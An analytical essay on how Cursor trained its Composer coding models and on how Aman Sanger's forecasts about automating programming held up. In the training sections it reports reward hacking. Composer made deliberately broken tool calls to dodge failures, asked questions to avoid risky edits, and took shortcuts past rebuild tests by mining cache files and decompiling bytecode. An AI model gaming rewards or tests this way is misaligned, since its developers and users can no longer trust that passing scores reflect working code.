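Many RL methods divide each attempt's advantage over the average by the standard deviation of its group. Cursor doesn't, because the division can magnify trivial differences. Suppose all four attempts solve the task, but one scores 0.99 instead of 1 because its style is slightly worse. Its score is only 0.0075 below the average, but the division turns that into −1.7. A failed attempt in the earlier example would count as −1, so the model would learn more from a trivial lapse in style than from a failure.

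Cursor also rewarded good style and communication, and charged the model for effort:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x combines tokens, tool calls and turns, while k and q set the shape of the curve. One more unit of effort adds (1 + kx)^(−q) to the penalty. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, for example, the 100th unit adds a tenth as much as the first. The penalty for a wasted step is therefore larger on a small fix than on a task that takes hundreds of steps.

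Even so, the model picked up unwanted habits, such as leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments or using the terminal as its only tool. The team watched for these and added further rewards to discourage some of them.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 (77.8) | 58.0 (65.4) |
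| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 (75.1) |

The figures in brackets are the developers' own. CursorBench uses tasks from the working sessions of Cursor's engineers. The median task requires changing 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in two common versions of SWE-bench, and the instructions are shorter and vaguer. This makes CursorBench more realistic, but it is also the test most similar to Composer's training. Composer 2 beat Kimi by 25 points on CursorBench, but by less than one point on SWE-bench Multilingual, where the Kimi score is Moonshot's own figure. The gain of 11 to 14 points on Terminal-Bench is better evidence that the improvement extends beyond Cursor's own kind of task.

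During Composer 2's RL training, both its average score and its best score out of several attempts rose. This is decent evidence, at least on Cursor's tasks, against the strong form of some researchers' doubt that RL teaches models anything new. They argue that RL mostly makes a model produce on the first try what it could already produce in many tries, in which case the average score should rise while the best score stays flat.

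In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks argue for specialising. They say a model's weights have limited capacity, so it helps to devote all of it to software engineering in Cursor. This is nearly the opposite of Sanger's 2023 view that one general model transfers well to everything. Composer 2 relied on both ideas, as Moonshot did the general training, Cursor supplied the specialised tasks and rewards, and Fireworks ran the model during RL. This division of labour is close to what Sanger predicted in 2022.

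### The undisclosed base model

Cursor's launch post for Composer 2 did not mention Kimi. Reports of the connection raised the question of whether Kimi's licence allowed this use. On 20 March 2026, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor had access to Kimi through Fireworks under an "authorized commercial partnership". Sanger wrote the same day, "It was a miss to not mention the Kimi base", and promised to do better with the next model.

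Moonshot owns the model, so its statement largely settles whether Cursor had permission to use it. But customers had reasons to want to know which base model Cursor had used. handyai warns in *Model Drop* that a base model trained in Beijing can rule a product out for government and regulated users. The omission also made it look as if abilities that came from Moonshot were the result of Cursor's own training. Cursor did change its practice. Rush names Kimi openly in *A technical report on Composer 2*, as does the announcement of Composer 2.5.

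### Training on live users

Simulating a programmer's computer is easier than simulating the programmer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor applied Tab's method to Composer. Cursor collects billions of tokens from real sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights and checks the new version on its benchmarks before releasing it. The cycle takes about five hours. A/B tests on Composer 1.5 showed modest gains. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3%.

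The engineers who built the system say that users' reactions are noisy, so training needs large batches of data to make progress. They also say that training on reactions to an older version of the model is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor also ran into reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what its designers wanted. Cursor at first discarded attempts with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to avoid a bad score by making a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor then began counting such calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor had to change the reward to keep the editing rate from collapsing.

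Jackson and colleagues argue that a model can't get away with cheating as easily with real users, who want working code, as in a simulation, where cheating produces a higher score. This is only partly convincing, because users can't object to a bug they haven't found, and most of their feedback arrives within an hour. A bad edit can stay in the code unnoticed for months and still count as a success if success is measured by whether users keep the edit.

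### Composer 2.5 and the sale to SpaceX

Composer 2.5 came out on 18 May 2026, still based on Kimi K2.5. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that its training used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2's. In one type of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working codebase, and the model has to rebuild it so that the original tests pass. Composer found shortcuts here too. It once recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover Python cache file, and another time it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party API. In 2024 Sanger trusted tests more than other kinds of checks, but a passing test doesn't show how the model produced the code.

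Cursor also changed how it corrects the model's small mistakes. One wrong tool call among hundreds hardly affects the final reward. The team therefore inserts a hint at that step, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the model's token probabilities. It then trains the model to produce the changed probabilities without the hint.

Composer 2.5 costs $0.50 per million prompt tokens and $2.50 per million generated tokens, but the default fast mode costs $3 and $15. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports scores of 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual and 63.2% on a newer CursorBench. "Matches" slightly overstates the result. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 came third behind those two models on a number of independent coding tests, with 63 on the Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index. Still,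 third place at that price fits Sanger's 2024 claim about RL and smaller models fairly well, as Cursor's researchers think Kimi is probably smaller than the closed models it competes with.

In April 2026 Cursor wrote that it had been "bottlenecked by compute" and announced a partnership with SpaceX, which gave it access to the Colossus data centres of Elon Musk's xAI. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX partners with Cursor on AI training, floats potential $60B acquisition* (2026) reports that SpaceX could buy Cursor for $60 billion by the end of the year or pay $10 billion for the collaboration. By May, Cursor and SpaceX's AI division, SpaceXAI, were training a much larger model from scratch, with ten times as much total compute.

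SpaceX took up the option in June. The Next Web's *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official, days after its record IPO* describes the deal as all-stock. Sanger (2026) wrote on X, "Excited to train some very strong models!" The purchase closed on 14 August, according to Crowdfund Insider's *SpaceX Completes Acquisition of Cursor, Advancing AI Compute Strategy*.

The partnership released its first model, Grok 4.5, in July. Musk called it "Opus-class", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Grok 4.6 followed in August and scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. According to 9to5Mac, that was level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and one point behind Anthropic's Fable 5. Grok 4.6 scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on some coding tests; tbreak lists 65.9% against 73% on DeepSWE, and 26% against 34.6% on Terminal-Bench.

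Grok 4.7, built on a larger base model, narrowed the gap. In Cursor's own comparison, it scored 71.0% on DeepSWE, between Fable 5.1 at 70.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 72.7%. On CursorBench 4.0 it scored 46.3%, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 41.7% but behind Fable 5.1 at 51.8%. The comparison also covers office work and electrical engineering, and Grok 4.7 beat both models in electrical engineering. In 2023 Sanger expected to rent general models from someone else, but his team is now helping to train one.

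## How fast programming will be automated: Sanger's forecasts and the record

Sanger made his most testable forecast in August 2023, five months after GPT-4's release. He told Latent Space that he wasn't sure how far agents could get with a GPT-4-level model, but he expected them to work for "almost any kind of reasonably well-scoped coding tasks" with "a 4.5 or a 5".

His predictions from 2022 are harder to score. In May of that year he wrote that "the age of pure software is over", which is too vague to test. In an October thread about bets to make if powerful AI was coming soon, he expected governments to prevent monopolies on intelligence. Four years later no company has such a monopoly, but competition explains that better than government action. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have leading models, and Chinese developers release open models that are some months behind.

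### Why he expected agents to work

Sanger thought too few people were giving models tools. His example was AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests. Its model solved only about 28% of HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, yet the system did as well as the median contestant. It generated many candidate programs and test cases, ran the tests and used the results to choose among the programs. GPT-4 solved about 85% of the same exercises with a simple prompt, so Sanger expected it to do much better with AlphaCode's method. GPT-4 could also read the output of a failed test and correct the code.

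The agents Cursor had tried so far were disappointing because they produced a lot of code at once, and checking it was so hard that users might have done better to write it themselves. Sanger preferred small steps with a visible result, as in OpenAI's Code Interpreter, where someone who asks for a chart can more or less see whether it is wrong. He thought a very rigorous set of tests would solve the checking problem, but he found it painful to write one massive prompt describing everything in advance.

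In the same interview he spoke of models producing 90% or 95% of the code. He gave no date. He was arguing that autocomplete would not suit such a world, so Cursor had to control the whole editor. The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of how much it does alone. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

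### Did the forecast come true?

To score the forecast, we can call a task "well scoped" if another programmer could do it from the description and tell when it was finished. An agent "works" if people can use its result without redoing it, and "almost any" should mean at least nine tasks in ten.

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. SWE-bench Verified is a fair first test because it consists of real GitHub issues that human reviewers judged clear enough to solve. In OpenAI's own runs, GPT-4.5 solved 38% of them and GPT-5 about 75%. These scores may overstate the models' ability. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Truell said that models could produce the right file paths and function names for SWE-bench problems without seeing the codebase, because their training data contained so much of the material. Sanger added that labs might filter out the benchmark's solutions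 but were unlikely to leave out the popular repositories.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. It put GPT-4 at about 5 minutes and GPT-5 at 2 hours and 17 minutes. At an 80% success rate, GPT-5's limit was only about 25 minutes. These are mostly well-specified tasks that a program can score, so they fit Sanger's wording. GPT-5 was a large advance, but it fell short of doing almost any well-scoped task.

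The models of 2026 came much closer, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, his set of tools for running JavaScript, to another programming language. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the move took 11 days with one engineer supervising Claude. GitHub took about three and a half months to rebuild the software behind its Copilot agent, a job of more than 800,000 lines. The AI bill was about $120,000, and the engineer who did most of the work estimated that the rebuild would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

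Both are successes that someone chose to publish, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, also owns Bun. A port is also about as well scoped as a large task can be, since the new program should do what the old one does.

Models still have trouble with work that has a less definite goal. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. On research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings.

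Much of that work is neither coding nor well scoped, so Epoch's result doesn't refute Sanger, but it does show how much his qualification excludes. He was right about which tasks agents would master first, but he expected a model that could do them roughly a year too early.

### Strong planners and cheap workers

In October 2024 Cursor was already using a frontier model to sketch code changes and a cheaper model to write them into the file, which saved expensive tokens. Sanger predicted that month that the work would be split further, with a very capable model writing a high-level plan, a mid-range model turning it into rough code and a small model making the edits.

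Cursor later tested the idea on a much larger scale. Lin (2026), in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, describes a swarm of agents that had to build the database SQLite in Rust from its documentation alone. Planner agents split the goal into pieces for worker agents to code. Some runs used one model for everything, while others paired a frontier planner with a fast, inexpensive worker. Every mix produced similar quality, but the costs varied enormously.

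Suppose, for example, that the planner writes 5% of the tokens and the workers' tokens cost a tenth as much as the planner's. The bill is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145 of what the frontier model would cost alone, or almost seven times less. If the planner has to write 20% of the tokens, because it must explain more or repair the workers' mistakes, the bill is less than four times smaller.

Lin suspects that the separation also helps the agents stay focused. A planner never fills its context with low-level detail, and a worker can use all of its context for one narrow job. But separate planners can also conflict, and two of them sometimes built the same concept in different ways, with no information about each other.

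With Grok 4.5, the swarm passed 80% of a hidden set of SQL tests in four hours, while an older version went wrong and had to stop before its second hour. That is impressive, but a database that fails one test in five is too unreliable to trust with data. SQLite's source code is also public, so the models had probably seen it in training. Sanger had pointed out the same problem with SWE-bench.

An earlier Cursor swarm tried to build a web browser. Willison notes that it wrote over a million lines of code, but Lin concedes that the result "fell far short of polished software". Willison expected someone to build a full browser mostly with AI by 2029.

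Cheap models do seem to do worse when they handle a whole request alone. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* discusses Cursor figures in which users accepted code from more expensive models more often. This doesn't contradict Lin's result, since his workers had a strong model's plan to follow.

Sanger also thought that models should spend more computation on hard problems. He guessed that between one query in a hundred and one in a thousand might need a model with 100 trillion parameters. Training one for so few queries seemed wasteful to him, so he preferred a smaller model that could run for longer when necessary. He thought OpenAI's o1, the first well-known model of this kind, was a very early version, and he found it painful to use because it showed no output until it had finished.

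He said that deciding which requests need the stronger model was an open problem, because a weak model may not detect that a task is beyond its ability. Lin's design avoids part of this problem because the strongest model receives the whole task first and selects what to delegate.

### Finding bugs and reviewing code

In 2024, Sanger was struck by how bad models were at finding bugs. Even o1 did poorly when simply asked to find one. He blamed the training data, which contained trillions of tokens of code but few examples of someone finding and fixing a real bug. He thought models already understood code well enough to learn the skill with "a little bit" of nudging. One method was to have a modest model insert bugs into working code, which is easier than finding them, and train a better model to detect them.

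Models have since become very good at finding at least one kind of bug, security vulnerabilities. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (November 2026) that organisations were racing to patch flaws AI had found, and that the patches could themselves cause glitches. According to Lin, Cursor has also used its swarm to find and fix vulnerabilities in open-source software. Sanger was right that the weakness was temporary, but "a little bit" probably understates what it took to overcome it, because developers also spent those two years building stronger models and training them far more heavily on code.

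Security flaws are also a favourable case, because a working attack proves the flaw is real. With ordinary bugs, someone has to know what the program was meant to do and how much a mistake would matter. Asif said on the podcast that an edge case might be unacceptable in a database but harmless in an experiment.

This also limits Sanger's argument for letting models judge other models' work. He thought checking should be easier than generating, just as verifying a mathematical proof is often much easier than finding one. But code, unlike a proof, usually comes without a demonstration that it is correct, so the reviewer has to imagine the inputs that might break it. Epoch also found that models preferred their own output to better human work, a bias that makes them worse reviewers.

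Sanger also said that human code review "kind of sucks", because reviewers spend a long time trying to understand unfamiliar code and often still miss the bugs. Normal review has to suit both the author and the reviewer. He argued that when a model writes the code, designers don't need to worry much about the author's experience, so they can build the whole process around the reviewer and point out the parts that matter.

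The volume of code has made this more urgent. At 400 lines an hour, a brisk pace for careful review, one person would need about 1,340 hours to read as much code as Bun contained. That is nearly eight months of full-time work, but the port took 11 days, so tests must have done most of the checking.

In a later episode of Latent Space, Cursor's staff said that review becomes a new bottleneck once agents write more of the code. They described testing and video reviews as two main features of the company's cloud agents. A video lets the reviewer watch the changed program before reading any code, which is similar to what Sanger had in mind.

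### Whether faster coding speeds up AI research

If AI can do the engineering in AI research, it may speed up its own improvement. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Sanger said that even with unlimited money, research would be limited by a shortage of very good engineering. A new design such as the transformer, the basis of today's language models, needs a lot of difficult code before it runs efficiently on thousands of chips. He thought research would go much faster if that work became ten times easier. Lunnemark thought the field was short of ideas instead. Asif leaned towards Lunnemark's view, although he would have spent the money on as much computing power as possible.

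The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic* (November 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up likely came from AI helping with the research. In October, however, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its code. Cursor complained that year of a shortage of computing power.

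### The programmer's job

Lunnemark, not Sanger, said on the podcast that agents would not take over all of programming. He argued that people often don't know what they want until they have seen a first version and can change it. Sanger similarly said that in his own work he would rather try something in code and revise it quickly than plan it all in advance.

He spoke about the future of engineers again in February 2025, in a talk available as Peak XV's *Cursor's Aman Sanger on the Journey from 0-$100M in 12 Months*. Buteau's *Lessons from Aman Sanger* paraphrases him as saying that strong engineers with AI tools would be more productive than fully autonomous AI coworkers for a long time, and that simple, clearly described applications could go straight from prompt to code, while demanding products would still need an engineer's judgement. The paraphrase should be read with some caution,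 because Buteau's list elsewhere credits Sanger with a remark that Truell made.

By November 2025 Sanger expected programmers to have a more supervisory role. In Business Today's *‘Paranoia is daily life’* (2025), he predicts that programming will soon feel like "reviewing the work of a number of interns". A month later Truell warned against delegating too much. *Cursor CEO warns vibe coding builds ‘shaky foundations’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports his view that software built by vibe coding (accepting AI-written code without looking closely at it) eventually starts to crumble.

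The comparison with interns has held up fairly well so far. It fits Sumner's rewrite and the steering that Google's engineers still do, but it understates the models' speed, since an intern couldn't write half a million lines in 11 days.

### More code and more value

In April 2025 Sanger wrote on X that Cursor was producing almost a billion lines of accepted code a day, and that the whole world produced only a few billion. Even if a million people used Cursor every day, that would be almost 1,000 lines each, far more than most programmers finish in a day. Users later rewrite or delete a lot of the code they accept, so the figure is better evidence of heavy use than of finished software.

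Studies of programmers' output suggest the same thing. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered developers to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reverted did not rise. This is good evidence that the extra code was not mostly bad. But developers under such an order can also divide the same work into more pull requests, and teams tend to revert only the mistakes they notice.

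According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match.

The gap is about what one would expect if coding is only part of the work. Suppose coding takes up a share f of the time needed for a release, and AI makes it s times faster. The rate of releases then rises by a factor of:

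1 / (1 − f + f/s)

A 180% increase in activity corresponds to s = 2.8. If coding is 36% of the work, the formula gives a factor of 1.3, which matches the 30% increase in releases that the researchers found. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 56%, because people would still have to decide what to build, review it and get it to users. This is only an illustration, since coding activity is not the same as coding speed. But it suggests that AI could automate most coding without transforming the output of software companies, unless it also takes over the other work.

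### Sanger's commercial interest

Sanger sells the product that all these forecasts favour, which is the obvious objection to them. Forbes put his stake in the company at 4.5% in 2025, according to Business Today. The Pragmatic Engineer raises the same objection to Cursor's cost comparisons between models, since the company gains if its own model, Composer, looks cheapest.

Sanger's commercial interest doesn't always favour the fastest automation, however. While Cursor was mainly an editor, it needed models that wrote most of the code and programmers who still wanted an editor, which is roughly the future he described in February 2025. As the company moved towards selling agents, he increasingly described the programmer as a reviewer. He may have been following the evidence, since agents improved a great deal in those months, but each view suited the business when he expressed it.

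A seller's forecast can still be accurate. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also expected too little. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic but came closer than most. Progress was unusually fast in that period, which favored people who habitually predict fast progress, so the leaders may do worse if it slows. Sanger's 2023 forecast about agents was also slightly too optimistic, in that it was right in substance but early.
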